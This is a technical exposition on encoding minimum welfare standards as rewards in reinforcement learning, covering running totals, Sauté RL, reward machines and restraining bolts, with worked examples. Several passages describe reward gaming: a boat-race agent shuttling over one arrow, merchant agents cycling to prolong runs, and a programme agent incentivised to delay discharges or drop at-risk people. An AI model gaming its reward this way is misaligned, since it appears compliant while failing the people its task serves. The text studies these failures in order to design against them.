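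Some designers would refuse to trade welfare for any amount of output. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a reward function can encode only goals that involve neither incomparability nor incommensurability. A welfare floor with absolute priority over output rules out such trades, and Skalse and Abate show that, except in trivial cases, a single Markov reward can't reproduce strict priority between two returns. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) instead use a reward with two components, in which the second matters only when the first is tied. They report that, unlike in constrained MDPs, optimal policies then keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward.

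### Caution about the total

A designer may also want shortfalls in a total to count for more than surpluses. Take again the choice between a sure 5 and an even chance of 11 or 0, with a threshold of 4. One way to favour the safe option is to score a total G as

f(G) = G − 2 · max(0, 4 − G)

The sure option then scores 5. The gamble scores 11 or −8, an average of 1.5, so the safe option wins.

No Markov reward can turn G into f(G) across all sequences of states and actions. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all such sequences in the same order, and γ is at least 0.5, then one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. This rules out the standard risk-averse utility functions as well as the bent line above, because the value of a gamble depends on how much the agent has already collected. For example, an agent can risk a zero if it has already collected 10,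 but not if it has collected only 1.

The result applies only to caution about the total. A penalty of (3 − w)² for each month in which welfare, w, is below 3 gives deeper shortfalls more weight, and it is still an ordinary reward because it depends only on that month's welfare.

Skalse and Abate mention an exception. If the environment branches like a tree, so that only one history leads to each state, a Markov reward can transform the return in any way the designer likes. They give this little weight because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward would not carry over to another one. Still, the exception shows that the obstacle in other environments is that the state leaves out part of the past, since each state in such a tree already contains all of it.

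### What a larger state can fix

All these impossibility results hold the state description fixed. Bowling and colleagues begin instead with preferences over histories. If those preferences satisfy the four classical axioms of expected utility, there is a utility u for every history h, and the designer can reward each step t by the change it makes:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

The undiscounted sum of these rewards is the utility of the complete history. A reward that represents the utility therefore always exists, but computing it generally requires remembering the entire past. In practice, we need to know how short a summary of the past is enough to compute it.

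One bit of added state is enough for Ana and Ben. The bit, m, is 1 if the programme helped Ana in the current round and 0 if it didn't. The reward is −1 for not helping Ben while m is 0, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, all three acceptable policies score 0 and "help neither" scores −4.74. This meets the equal criterion, which was impossible without the extra bit. Adding a reward of 0.1 for each month without help also gives the two "exactly one" policies the highest returns, 0.47 and 0.53, compared with 0 for helping both and −3.74 for helping neither.

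Bowling and colleagues trace the original failure to their fifth axiom, which lets an earlier step change the strength of a later preference but not reverse it. When the goal is to help exactly one person, helping Ana reverses the preference about whether to help Ben. With m in the state, Ben's turn after helping Ana and Ben's turn after not helping her are different states.

The bit is even more useful when help can fail. Suppose each attempt works with probability 0.8, and m records whether helping Ana worked. Helping only Ana meets the duty 80 per cent of the time. Helping both meets it 96 per cent of the time but always uses two months of support. A policy that reads m and helps Ben only when helping Ana failed also reaches 96 per cent, but uses an average of 1.2 months.

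Adding memory does not let an ordinary reward express ConSat or a cap on the chance of a breach, because both conflict with the classical axioms themselves. Bowling and colleagues add that constrained objectives violate a weaker principle, sequential consistency, which they consider much harder to reject than independence. It requires that if one way of continuing from a possible situation is better beforehand, it is still better once that situation arises.

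The 10 per cent cap in the earlier coin-toss example also violates this principle. Plan A, which carries a 20 per cent risk, is within the cap before the toss but exceeds it once the coin has landed and the agent has to choose. A designer who wants such a cap has to specify when the programme calculates the risk, and needs a constraint as well as a reward.

### A short test

An ordinary reward is enough if each breach is visible in the current step and only the expected frequency of breaches matters. The first condition fails if two histories end in the same step but deserve different verdicts, in which case the state needs more memory. The second fails if the standard limits a probability or an expected value, in which case added memory alone won't be enough.

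| Standard | What the verdict depends on | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As few months below 3 as possible | This month's welfare | Plain reward |
| As many people at 3 or more each month as possible | Everyone's welfare this month | Plain reward |
| As few people as possible who ever fall below 3 | Whether each person has fallen before | One bit per person |
| Never two months running below 3 | This month and last month | A short counter |
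| Running surplus never negative | All earlier surpluses and shortfalls | A running total |
| Chance of any breach this year at most p | All the paths a policy might produce | Memory and a constraint |
| Expected return from welfare at least c | All the paths a policy might produce | A constraint |

The first and third rows are easy to confuse. Suppose that, out of 100 people, policy A leaves 10 below the threshold of 3 for a year, and policy B leaves 50 below it for one month each. Policy A causes 120 person-months below the threshold and policy B causes 50, so a plain monthly penalty favours B (ignoring discounting). If the goal is to minimise how many people ever fall below the threshold, A is better, and the reward must penalise only each person's first fall.

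## Adding a running total to the state

A reward based on welfare alone cannot express the running-surplus floor, because two people at the same welfare level may have built up different surpluses. Adding the surplus to the state removes this obstacle. The designer then has to choose what to accumulate, where the total starts, how it changes each month and what happens when it reaches its limit.

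### Choosing the total and its limit

For the running-surplus floor, let u be the surplus so far. It starts at 0, or at the opening credit if the standard grants one, and each month

uₜ = uₜ₋₁ + (wₜ − 3)

A breach occurs when u falls below 0. On path D (4, 2, 2, 8), that happens in the third month. The agent now sees the pair (w, u), and its policy can include rules such as "support whenever w is 3 and u is less than 2".

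Other quantities give other standards:

| Added to the total each month | Starting value | Standard if the total must never go below 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| w − 3 | 0 | Running surplus never negative |
| w − 3 if w is below 3, otherwise 0 | d | Total shortfall at most d |
| −1 if w is below 3, otherwise 0 | k | At most k months below 3 |

The choice of row determines whether good months can make up for bad ones. They can only under the running surplus, because a cap on total shortfall or on bad months gives no credit for good months. With k = 0, the cap on bad months is the same as the every-month floor.

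At the limit, the designer can remove every action that might cross it, or leave the actions available and attach a penalty to crossing.

### A two-step example

A small problem from *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) shows how adding the total to the state helps the agent. The budget is 1. The first step costs 0 or 1 with equal chance, whatever the agent does. At the second step the agent can "spend", which costs 1 and earns 10, or "hold", which costs and earns nothing.

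| Policy at the second step | Average reward | Average total cost | Chance of a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always hold | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Spend only if the first cost was 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 5 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Always spend | 10 | 1.5 | 1/2 |

If the agent doesn't know the first cost, spending with any probability risks a total of 2, so it can comply only by always holding, which earns 0. An agent that remembers the first cost can spend exactly when the budget allows, so it earns 5 on average and never breaches the budget. Raising the reward for spending widens the gap without limit.

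The table also shows why a policy made for a weaker standard can fail this one. Suppose the designer limits the expected total cost to 1. Tossing a coin is as good as spending only after a first cost of 0 under this limit, because both policies have the same average reward and cost. Standard methods for expected-cost limits look for policies that depend on the state alone, which here means the coin toss, and that policy breaches the budget a quarter of the time.

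If the designer instead allows a 50 per cent chance of a breach, the best policy is to spend every time. That policy breaches the budget only when the first cost is 1, which happens half the time, so its chance of a breach is exactly at the allowed limit.

Tightening the budget does not solve the problem. An expected-cost limit of 0.5 prevents breaches only by forcing the agent to hold every time. With a 50 per cent chance limit and a budget of 0.5, the agent perversely spends after a first cost of 1, taking the total to 2, because the first cost already exceeds the reduced budget and spending can't make a breach any more likely. After a first cost of 0, spending would add to the chance of a breach, so the agent holds.

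McMahan and Zhu also argue that the overrun can be made arbitrarily large by making the first cost rarer and larger. In their version, the first cost alone can exceed the budget whatever the agent does, so no policy could have complied. But the overrun can be just as large when the agent can decline the risk. Suppose an optional action costs 50 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. Its expected cost is 0.5, so an expected-cost limit of 1 allows it, but if the cost of 50 occurs, the agent exceeds the budget by 49.

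### Keeping only the safe pairs

McMahan and Zhu turn an anytime constraint into an ordinary MDP over pairs of a state and an accumulated cost. For a budget B and a fixed number of steps, the construction is:

1. Start with the initial state and a total of 0.
2. For each pair, keep only the actions whose every possible cost leaves the total at B or less.
3. For each action that remains, add every pair that might come next.
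4. After the last step, solve the resulting MDP with any standard method.

In the two-step example, the second step has two pairs. With a total of 0 the agent may spend or hold, and with a total of 1 it may only hold. The pairs are worth 10 and 0, which gives the average of 5.

This construction works forwards so that it lists only totals that can arise, whereas planning methods usually work backwards from the last step. McMahan and Zhu prove that an optimal policy for the new MDP is optimal among all policies that satisfy the constraint, including those that use the full history. Such a policy never has to randomise, but a limit on an expectation or a probability often requires randomisation.

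Costs may be negative, so the running-surplus floor fits directly, with 3 − w as each month's cost and the opening credit as the budget.

Step 2 checks only one step ahead, so it can leave in place an action that may lead to a breach of the floor later. Suppose a person in the support programme has welfare of 3 and a surplus of 2, and three months remain. If the programme spends elsewhere, welfare may fall to 2, and support may then fail twice in a row. The surplus would go to 1, then 0, then −1. The chance of this is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2.4 per cent, so a floor that must hold with probability one rules out spending elsewhere. The solver detects this because it assigns minus infinity to any pair with no permitted action and to any action that might lead to such a pair. With only two months left, the programme may spend elsewhere now if it supports the person next month.

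If a programme has no end date, a long enough run of failed support could use up any surplus, and there is always some chance of such a run. The programme could therefore never spend on other output while welfare is at 3. For anyone who starts at 3 or more, the running-surplus floor then permits exactly the same actions as the every-month floor, so the surplus can't be used. A designer who wants people to be able to draw on a surplus has to set an end date or accept some chance of a breach.

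Exact planning under an anytime constraint is NP-hard in general, because the number of possible totals can grow very quickly. In McMahan and Zhu's tests, on problems with one state, two actions and random costs, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. A version that rounds the totals handled 100 steps in two seconds, with a guarantee that costs would not exceed the budget by more than 10 per cent.

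### Counting down a safety budget

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, leave every action available and rely on a penalty. "Sauté" is short for "safety augmented". The added variable z is the remaining budget, which starts at d and changes by

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − lₜ) / γₗ

where lₜ is the safety cost of the step and γₗ is the discount factor for safety costs. While z is at least 0, the agent pays the ordinary cost of its task. Once z is negative, it pays an infinite cost at every step. Any policy with a finite expected cost therefore stays within the budget with probability one.

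Computers can't train an agent on infinite costs, so Sootla and colleagues replace infinity with a large number n. The guarantee then holds only approximately, but the method changes only the environment and works with almost any learning algorithm.

They assume that safety costs are never negative, so an overspent budget stays overspent. Their argument therefore covers a cap on bad months or on total shortfall, but not a running surplus that good months can restore.

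Dividing by the safety discount γₗ makes an unused budget grow when γₗ is below 1, because later costs are discounted more. Suppose each month below 3 costs 1, the budget is 3 and γₗ is 0.9. After twelve months at 3 or above, the remaining budget is 10.6. An endless run of months below 3 has a discounted cost of 10, so the person could then stay below 3 for ever without a breach. Sootla and colleagues set γₗ to 1 in all their experiments, which avoids this.

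Those experiments, from 2022, used simulated control tasks. In one, the agent had to swing a pendulum upright with a safety budget of 30. The researchers trained each agent from five random seeds and tested the policies on 100 trajectories. Three standard learning algorithms stayed within the budget on every test trajectory once they had the added variable and the penalty. Versions that limited only the average cost exceeded it on some. (Even 500 clean trajectories would be compatible with a breach rate of about 0.6 per cent, so such a test can't establish probability one.)

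The researchers then removed the remaining budget from the state but kept the penalty. On a double pendulum, the agent became overcautious. It left much of its budget unused and did worse at the task, like the agent that always holds in the two-step example. On the single pendulum, the change did little harm, because every test started from nearly the same position and the agent had used about the same amount of its budget by any given time in each test. A designer who tests from only one starting point could easily conclude that the total is unnecessary.

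Since the budget is the starting value of z, one trained policy can serve several budgets. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, apart from a few breaches. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 improved compliance. In harder robot tasks with 46 or 56 state variables, a few trajectories still exceeded the budget. The method also does nothing to prevent breaches during training.

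### Goals about the distribution of the total

Ávila Pires and colleagues accumulate rewards instead of costs. They call the running total the stock, and update it by

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ + rₜ₊₁) / γ

The designer chooses a starting stock c₀ and a function f, and the agent maximises the average of f(c₀ + G), where G is the return. To set a floor g on the return, the designer can start the stock at −g and use f(x) = min(x, 0). The agent then minimises the average shortfall below g, so it finds a policy that is certain to reach g if one exists. If f(x) is instead 1 when x is positive and 0 otherwise, the agent maximises the chance that the return exceeds g.

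The earlier example offered a choice between a sure 5 and an even chance of 11 or 0, with a floor of 4. The sure option has no shortfall. The gamble has an average shortfall of 2 and reaches the floor only half the time, so the sure option scores better under either function.

Bäuerle and Ott introduced this kind of stock in 2011 to maximise conditional value-at-risk, which is the average return over the worst share τ of outcomes. For the gamble it is 0 when τ is 0.5, 3.67 when τ is 0.75, and 5.5, the plain average, when τ is 1. For the sure option it is always 5. The problem reduces to the shortfall goal because conditional value-at-risk equals the maximum over c₀ of

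−c₀ + (1/τ) · E[min(c₀ + G, 0)]

The planner can therefore solve the shortfall problem for many starting stocks and pick the best one. But conditional value-at-risk is still an average over the worst-off fraction τ, even when it is used as a minimum standard. With τ = 0.1, a floor of 3 is met even if one person in twenty ends up with 0, provided the next worst twentieth get at least 6.

Under a goal such as "any total below the floor is equally unacceptable", a policy scores 1 if it is certain to reach the floor and 0 otherwise. This score isn't the average of any function of the return, so no reward can express it, even with the stock in the state. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that a planner can still optimise it by keeping the whole distribution of returns, not just the average, for each pair of state and stock. Their proof requires a fixed end and no discounting.

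When a process has no fixed end, planning can fail even if the goal is only to maximise the chance of exceeding a threshold. Suppose "claim" earns 1 and ends the process, "wait" earns 0, and the goal is any positive total. Waiting one more step never reduces the chance of success, so the planner may wait at every step and never claim. An achievement obligation with no deadline has the same problem.

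All of these goals depend on the final total, so path D passes despite its breach in the third month. To enforce the running-surplus floor, the designer would also have to penalise a negative stock along the way or end the process when one occurs.

Ávila Pires and colleagues tested a deep-learning agent on a task similar to meeting a minimum standard. In a grid of sixteen squares, the agent had to collect at least a set return and finish as quickly as possible. The designer chose a weight that determined how much a shortfall in return mattered relative to extra steps.

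| Floor on the return | Steps an optimal policy needs, at most | Weight 50: average shortfall and steps | Weight 500: average shortfall and steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 10 | 0.05 and 10.8 | 0.00 and 13.0 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.14 and 11.0 | 0.04 and 12.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.20 and 11.6 | 0.00 and 11.8 |

The larger weight nearly eliminated the shortfalls but made the agent slower. An optimal agent would have behaved almost identically under both weights, so the researchers suspect that errors in the agent's estimates of future returns caused the difference.

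They also trained an agent to reach chosen scores in the video game Pong. Across twelve training runs, it averaged 1.90 when the target was 2 and −3.97 when the target was −4, but only 2.26 when the target was 4. They had to replace the stocks in the recorded experience with random ones, because otherwise the agent trained on too narrow a range of totals. The same problem could affect the support programme, since an agent that rarely has a surplus near 0 during training will learn little about what to do there.

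### Long-run averages and expected totals

Some standards require only that a long-run average reach a given level. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that moves between two outer places through a middle one. It must spend at least a third of its time in each outer place and as much of the rest as possible in the middle.

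No fixed set of weights on the three places produces this behaviour. If the middle has the highest weight, the agent spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the other two. If an outer place has the highest weight, the agent stays there permanently. If all three weights are equal, every policy scores the same. The same tie arose earlier at λ = 2.5, when the best plan was an even mixture.

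Calvo-Fullana and colleagues put the weights themselves, known as Lagrange multipliers, into the state. After each stretch of time, the multiplier λ for a requirement c changes to

max(0, λ − η · (average reward in that stretch − c))

where η is a small step size. The multiplier rises while the agent is behind on that requirement and falls while it is ahead. Apart from the limit at 0, it is the accumulated deficit multiplied by a constant, so it is another running total. The agent learns what to do for every value of λ, and in operation the changing multipliers make it switch from place to place. If an operator freezes them, the agent goes back to a policy for fixed weights, which may fail.

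Under the paper's assumptions, which include the existence of a policy that exceeds every requirement, the long-run averages meet their requirements with probability one. In a 2021 simulation, the agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions respectively, and it did so in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps. But the guarantee applies to the average over an unlimited future, so the first two years could still be below 3.

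Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, also deal with long-run averages but keep a fixed reward. Their total z rises with each shortfall and falls with each surplus. If z′ is the total after the step, the reward is

r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

The function Φ is 0 when z is 0 or less. Above 0 it rises, gently at first and then in a straight line. The penalty for any one step therefore stays bounded, whereas Sauté RL imposes an infinite one. When the rewards are summed over the whole run, all the Φ terms cancel except the last, leaving the ordinary total reward minus Φ of the final z. A deficit that the agent makes up by the end of the run does not reduce this total, so this reward too can encode an average floor but not a running-surplus floor.

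Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the accumulated net shortfall after T steps grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. With a hundred times as many steps, this bound is about ten times as large, so the bound on the average shortfall per step falls to about a tenth. The lost reward has a bound of the same form. Their algorithm is the first computationally efficient one to achieve both bounds in this general setting. In tests over 32,000 steps, averaged across ten runs, it had less shortfall and lost less reward than an efficient method from earlier in 2026. The shortfalls of two older methods grew in proportion to time.

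A limit on the expected total cost calls for a different update. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, permit an action only if the lowest expected future cost after it fits within the remaining budget. They note that subtracting each actual cost from the budget works when outcomes are certain but not when they are random. In the two-step example, always holding complies with a limit of 0.5 on expected total cost. But if the first step costs 1, the remaining budget is −0.5, and even holding no longer fits. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore track a different quantity when outcomes are random.

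### Which standards a running total captures

A running total discards the order of events. Suppose one person has monthly welfare of 5, 2, 5 and 2, and another has 5, 5, 2 and 2. Both are now at 2 with a surplus of 2, and neither surplus has ever been negative. But only the second person has been below 3 for two months in a row. No reward or rule based on (w, u) can treat them differently. A count of bad months doesn't separate them either, because it is 2 for both. A standard for consecutive bad months needs the resetting counter described earlier, which is a simple reward machine.

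When a programme serves many people, the state also needs a separate total for each person. A single group total would let Ana's surplus cover Ben's shortfall.

| Standard | Does a running total capture it? | What the designer should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every-month floor | Yes, but it isn't necessary | Check this month's welfare |
| Running-surplus floor | Yes | Accumulate w − 3 and check it every month |
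| Consecutive-month limit | No | Use a counter that resets |
| Average floor | Yes | Accumulate w − 3 and check it at the end, or use a long-run method |
| Recovery deadline | No | Record the time since welfare fell below 3 |
| Sure floor | Yes, if the total captures the underlying standard | Remove every action that risks a breach |
| Chance limit | Only in part | Use the total to detect breaches, and add a constraint on their probability |
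| Expectation floor | No | Constrain the average over all possible paths |
| Headcount | No | Count the people at or above the threshold |
| Summed shortfall | Yes | Penalise each month's shortfall to reduce it, or accumulate shortfalls to cap it |
| Satisficing threshold | Yes, if value builds up over time | Accumulate overall value and compare it with x |

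## Writing the standard as a reward machine

A reward machine can take account of the order of events, unlike a running total. It records which of a fixed list of situations the person is in, such as "one low month so far" or "two low months running" (a low month is one with welfare below 3). Each month the machine moves to the next situation and gives a reward. The designer has to include enough situations to determine every verdict.

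### The parts of the machine

Toro Icarte and colleagues define a simple reward machine as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩ over a set of named conditions:

- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the one in which the machine starts.
- F is a set of terminal states, after which the machine gives no more reward. It may be empty.
- The update function δᵤ(u, σ) gives the next machine state when the machine is in u and σ is the set of conditions that hold at this step.
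- The reward function δᵣ(u, σ) gives the number the agent receives.

A labelling function L(s, a, s′) returns σ, the set of conditions that hold when action a takes the world from s to s′. The support programme needs only one condition, "low", which holds when the new welfare level is below 3.

In the general version, each machine state outputs a whole reward function instead of a number. A designer can then apply a penalty of (3 − w)² in one machine state and no penalty in another. An ordinary Markov reward is a machine with a single state.

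The agent sees the pair ⟨s, u⟩ and chooses its action accordingly. The pairs form a product MDP with transition probabilities

p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

The reward for the move is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)). It depends only on the current pair (s, u), the action and the next world state, so it is Markov again. Any policy has the same expected return in the product MDP as in the original world with the machine attached, so standard algorithms apply.

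Definitions of reward machines differ in what the reward can depend on, and this matters for minimum standards. In *RM-VLM* (2026), which builds reward machines from task descriptions in ordinary language, the reward depends only on the machine states before and after the step. Such a machine needs an extra state to penalise a low month but not a good one if both would otherwise lead to the same machine state.

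### Never three months running below 3

This standard needs four states, one for each value of the resetting counter described earlier: no current run of low months, one low month, two in a row, and breach.

| Machine state | After a month at 3 or above | After a month below 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| u₀: none | u₀, reward 0 | u₁, reward 0 |
| u₁: one | u₀, reward 0 | u₂, reward 0 |
| u₂: two running | u₀, reward 0 | breach, reward −1 |
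| Breach | terminal | terminal |

Suppose a person has just fallen to 2, so the pair is ⟨2, u₁⟩. If the programme supports them this month, and again next month if necessary, a breach requires both attempts to fail, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. If the programme spends elsewhere this month, welfare falls to 1 with probability 0.6. One month of support cannot lift it from 1 to 3, so a breach is then certain. Welfare stays at 2 with probability 0.4, and support next month then fails with probability 0.2. The total probability of a breach is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 68 per cent.

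At ⟨2, u₂⟩ the person's welfare is the same, but supporting them leaves a 20 per cent risk of a breach, and spending elsewhere makes the breach certain.

### At most two low months in any twelve

For this standard, the machine must track when each recent low month will drop out of the twelve-month window, not just how many there have been. For example, two people might each have had two low months in the last eleven. If the first person's were the latest two months, that person needs ten good months before another low one is allowed. If the second person's were ten and eleven months ago, one good month is enough.

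The machine therefore records the position of every low month in the last eleven. The twelfth month of the window is the one about to happen. The possible records are:

- no low month: 1
- one low month, in any of eleven positions: 11
- two low months, in any two of eleven positions: (11 × 10) / 2 = 55

These make 67, and the breach state brings the total to 68.

Each month, the machine adds one to every position in the record, drops any position that now exceeds eleven, and adds position 1 if the new month was low. A low month is a breach if the record already held two positions before this update. For example, from {3, 11}, a good month leads to {4}, while a low month is a breach because the month at position 11 still falls within the same twelve months.

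The machine starts with an empty record, so months before enrolment count as good. A designer who wants earlier hardship to count can start the machine from the person's history.

One of the 68 states is redundant. If the only low month on record was eleven months ago, it can't contribute to a breach, because the window will hold at most two low months before that month drops out. This state is therefore equivalent to the one with no low months, so the smallest possible machine has 67 states, 66 of them live.

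The smallest machine for "at most two in any n" has n(n − 1)/2 live states. With n = 3, this is the same standard as "never three running", and the formula gives three states, matching u₀, u₁ and u₂. WeaklyHard, a software package for rules of this kind, also builds a three-state automaton for "at least one hit in any three".

Engineers use these rules for control systems that can tolerate a few missed deadlines. For "at most two misses in any 300", the formula gives 44,850 states. De Maeyer, Hermanns and Maggio (2026) report about 45,000 in *Over-approximation of weakly-hard constraints for control systems verification (Extended)* and call this size a notorious obstacle to verification. Allowing more low months also enlarges the machine. "At most six in any twelve" needs 1,486 records by the direct count, plus the breach state.

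Every record that passes the twelve-month standard also passes the four-state one, because three low months in a row are also three low months within twelve. The reverse is not true, since a person with two low months, one good month and two more low months never has three low months in a row, but breaches the twelve-month standard in the fourth month, which is their third low month.

### Rewarding compliance or punishing a breach

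A reward machine can reward the agent for each month without a breach or penalise it for each month with one. If the programme always lasts the same number of months, the choice makes no difference, because the two returns differ only by a constant. The choice matters when the agent can influence how long the programme runs.

In *Reward Machines and Norms*, Alechina and Logan (2025) recommend giving a norm its own machine, separate from the reward for the agent's task, so that the same norm applies whatever the task is. De Giacomo and colleagues (2019) had already separated norms from the task reward with the restraining bolt, which consists of a labelling function and a list of specifications, each with a reward. Software turns each specification into an automaton, and the agent collects the reward at every step where the history so far satisfies the specification.

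Many norms are conditional, and an agent satisfies a conditional norm whenever the condition doesn't arise. The bolt therefore pays the agent for letting time pass. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, work through a case in which this defeats the purpose. A merchant in a dangerous area can pass a rock and a tree on the way to market. It earns 50 points for extracting ore or wood and 100 for each item it unloads at the market. The norm forbids taking wood from trees, and the bolt pays r for each step of compliance. The merchant has three main options:

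- obey the norm and sell only ore, which takes ten steps
- take the wood as well
- stay in the dangerous area for fifteen steps, failing to escape each time, and then lose 50 points

With γ = 0.9, obeying has a higher return than taking the wood only if r is above 103.1, and a higher return than staying put only if r is below 60, so no value of r gives obeying the highest return of the three.

The figure of 103.1 assumes that taking the wood forfeits r for a single step. Under the paper's definitions, one violation of an "always" specification should make the history permanently non-compliant, so the merchant would forfeit r at every later step too. Any r between about 22 and 60 would then give obedience the highest return. The upper limit remains because it comes from rewarding each additional step. Neufeld and colleagues report that agents in their experiments got stuck in cycles that prolonged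 the run.

Punishing the violation removes the upper limit. If the bolt gives no reward for compliance and penalises the merchant for taking wood, any penalty above 103.1 works. Staying in the dangerous area then brings only the final loss of 50.

Rewarding good steps can also go wrong when the agent is supposed to make progress. Alechina and Logan describe a simulated boat race in which the agent earned 3 points each time it crossed an arrow in the right direction, so it learned to shuttle back and forth over one arrow. Their reward machine for the race gives 1 point only after the boat has passed all four arrows in order.

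In the support programme, an agent that earns a point for each month without a breach has a reason to delay discharging people who no longer need help. If the agent is penalised for breaches instead, and it decides who leaves, it has a reason to discharge the people most at risk, because at ⟨2, u₂⟩ support carries a 20 per cent risk of a penalty and discharge carries none. The designer can count discharge below 3 as a breach, or leave the discharge decision to someone else.

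### Violation formulas and resets

Neufeld and colleagues call their version a normative restraining bolt. Each norm has a formula that describes its violation, and each violation has a penalty. For a maintenance obligation, the formula is

eventually [trigger ∧ (¬deadline until ¬condition)]

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". For "from enrolment until discharge, keep welfare at 3 or more", this becomes: at some point the person enrols, and a low month comes before any month that follows the discharge. A low month counts as a breach even if it is the month of enrolment or of discharge.

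For an achievement obligation, the formula is

eventually [trigger ∧ (¬condition until deadline)]

Under this formula, welfare has returned too late if it first gets back to 3 in the deadline month. Labels can include the agent's action as well as the state of the world, so a norm can also require or forbid a particular action.

Once an "eventually" formula has come true, it stays true. Its automaton enters a final state it cannot leave, so the agent would receive the penalty at every later step, whatever it did. Like an absolute "never", this gives the agent no reason to help someone recover after a first low month.

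Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation. For an achievement obligation, or a duty that applies only at a single moment, the automaton returns to its initial state. For a maintenance obligation, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation, because the duty is still in force. The agent then receives one penalty for each low month and none for a good month.

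They tested this with a merchant that should avoid dangerous areas and, if attacked in one, give up its goods. The penalties were 5 for entering and 120 for keeping the goods. The merchant had to pass through one dangerous area, where it gave up its goods. It then avoided a second one, although it collected less as a result. Without the reset, it would have had no reason to avoid the second area, because it would have received the penalty either way.

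A permission is encoded as a reward that cancels the penalty for a violation. In another test, taking wood carried a 100-point penalty, but a second formula gave back 100 points if the merchant had no wood yet, and the merchant took wood exactly once. A designer could use the same method to excuse a low month caused by an operation. The permission formula must include the violation itself, as it does in the merchant's case, or the agent could collect the reward without having been penalised.

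Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, write the resets into the transition function of the product MDP. They prove that a policy that is optimal for every norm at once minimises the expected discounted number of violations of each. (Such a policy may not exist if norms conflict.) The reset rule thus determines what the agent minimises, and it miscounts in two cases:

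- **A low month at enrolment.** The automaton was in its "not in force" state just before, so it returns there. If the enrolment label holds for that month only, later low months cost nothing.
- **A low month at discharge.** The automaton returns to its "in force" state, so a low month after the person has left still costs a penalty.

A hand-written machine avoids both errors with two states, "in force" and "not in force". Enrolment always switches the duty on, and discharge always switches it off. The machine gives a penalty of 1 for each low month from the month of enrolment through the month of discharge, inclusive.

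The four-state machine needs a similar decision about what follows a breach. For a person with six low months in a row, the options are:

| After a breach, the machine | Penalties for six low months running |
| --- | --- |
| Stops | 1 |
| Returns to u₀ | 2 |
| Returns to u₂ | 4 |

If the machine stops after a breach, the agent has no further incentive to help that person. If it returns to u₀, the next two low months go without penalty. If it returns to u₂, it penalises every further low month until the person recovers, which is usually what "never three running" should mean.

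After a breach, the twelve-month machine should keep the positions of the two most recent low months instead of using either reset, because those positions are enough to judge every later month. For example, if a low month arrives when the record is {3, 9}, the machine should move to {1, 4}. Returning to the start would erase the person's history, and returning to {3, 9} would ignore the month that has just passed. The machine applies the penalty on the move to {1, 4}, so it needs no breach state.

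A programme with several norms runs one automaton for each, so the number of combined states is the product of the automata's sizes. For example, ten four-state machines, one for each of ten people, have about a million combinations of states. Neufeld and colleagues have since trained deep-learning agents with restraining bolts in the video game Pac-Man, partly to cope with this growth.

### What a finite machine cannot track

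A reward machine can count only up to a fixed limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe which rewards it can express in terms of regular expressions, the patterns that a finite-state machine can recognise. A reward machine can express a reward only if the reward depends on which of finitely many such patterns the history matches.

No finite reward machine can encode the running-surplus floor when the programme has no end date. Suppose a machine has 100 states. People who have had 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 100 months at welfare 10 have 101 different surpluses, so at least two of them must share a machine state. If both then fall to welfare 0 and stay there, the one with the smaller surplus breaches the floor first. The machine's output is the same for both every month, so it is wrong for one of them. A machine with more states can be correct for longer, but the same error eventually occurs.

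A fixed end date keeps the number of states finite. In a twelve-month programme, at most eleven months remain after the first, and each can use up at most 3 points, so any surplus above 33 can be treated as 33. The machine needs one state for each balance from 0 to 33 and one for a breach, which makes 35 in all. Capping the surplus a person may carry over also keeps the number finite, but it changes the standard.

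*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) extends reward machines with counters that hold whole numbers from 0 upwards. Each move can add a fixed amount to a counter or subtract 1 from it, and can depend on whether the counter is at 0. One counter can hold the running surplus. For a month at welfare 0, the machine subtracts three points one at a time, and records a breach if the counter is at 0 with points still to subtract. A machine with two counters can carry out any computation.

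Adding counters makes the product MDP larger, because the agent has to see their values as well as the machine state. Bester and colleagues keep it finite by fixing the length of each run, which limits how high a counter can go.

Counters can also make a machine look smaller than it is. The twelve-month standard needs only one live state and two countdown counters. Each low month sets a free counter to 11, and every counter above 0 goes down by one each month. A low month when both counters are above 0 is a breach. But two counters that run from 0 to 11 have up to 144 combinations, more than the 67 records they replace.

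Pushdown reward machines add a stack, a list of symbols that the machine can add to or remove from only at the top. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) uses one for an agent that must find treasure in a maze and then retrace its steps. Pushdown reward machines are more expressive than reward machines with one counter, but less expressive than those with two. A policy that reads the whole stack can grow exponentially in size with the length of the run, but its size doesn't depend on that length if it reads only the top k symbols.

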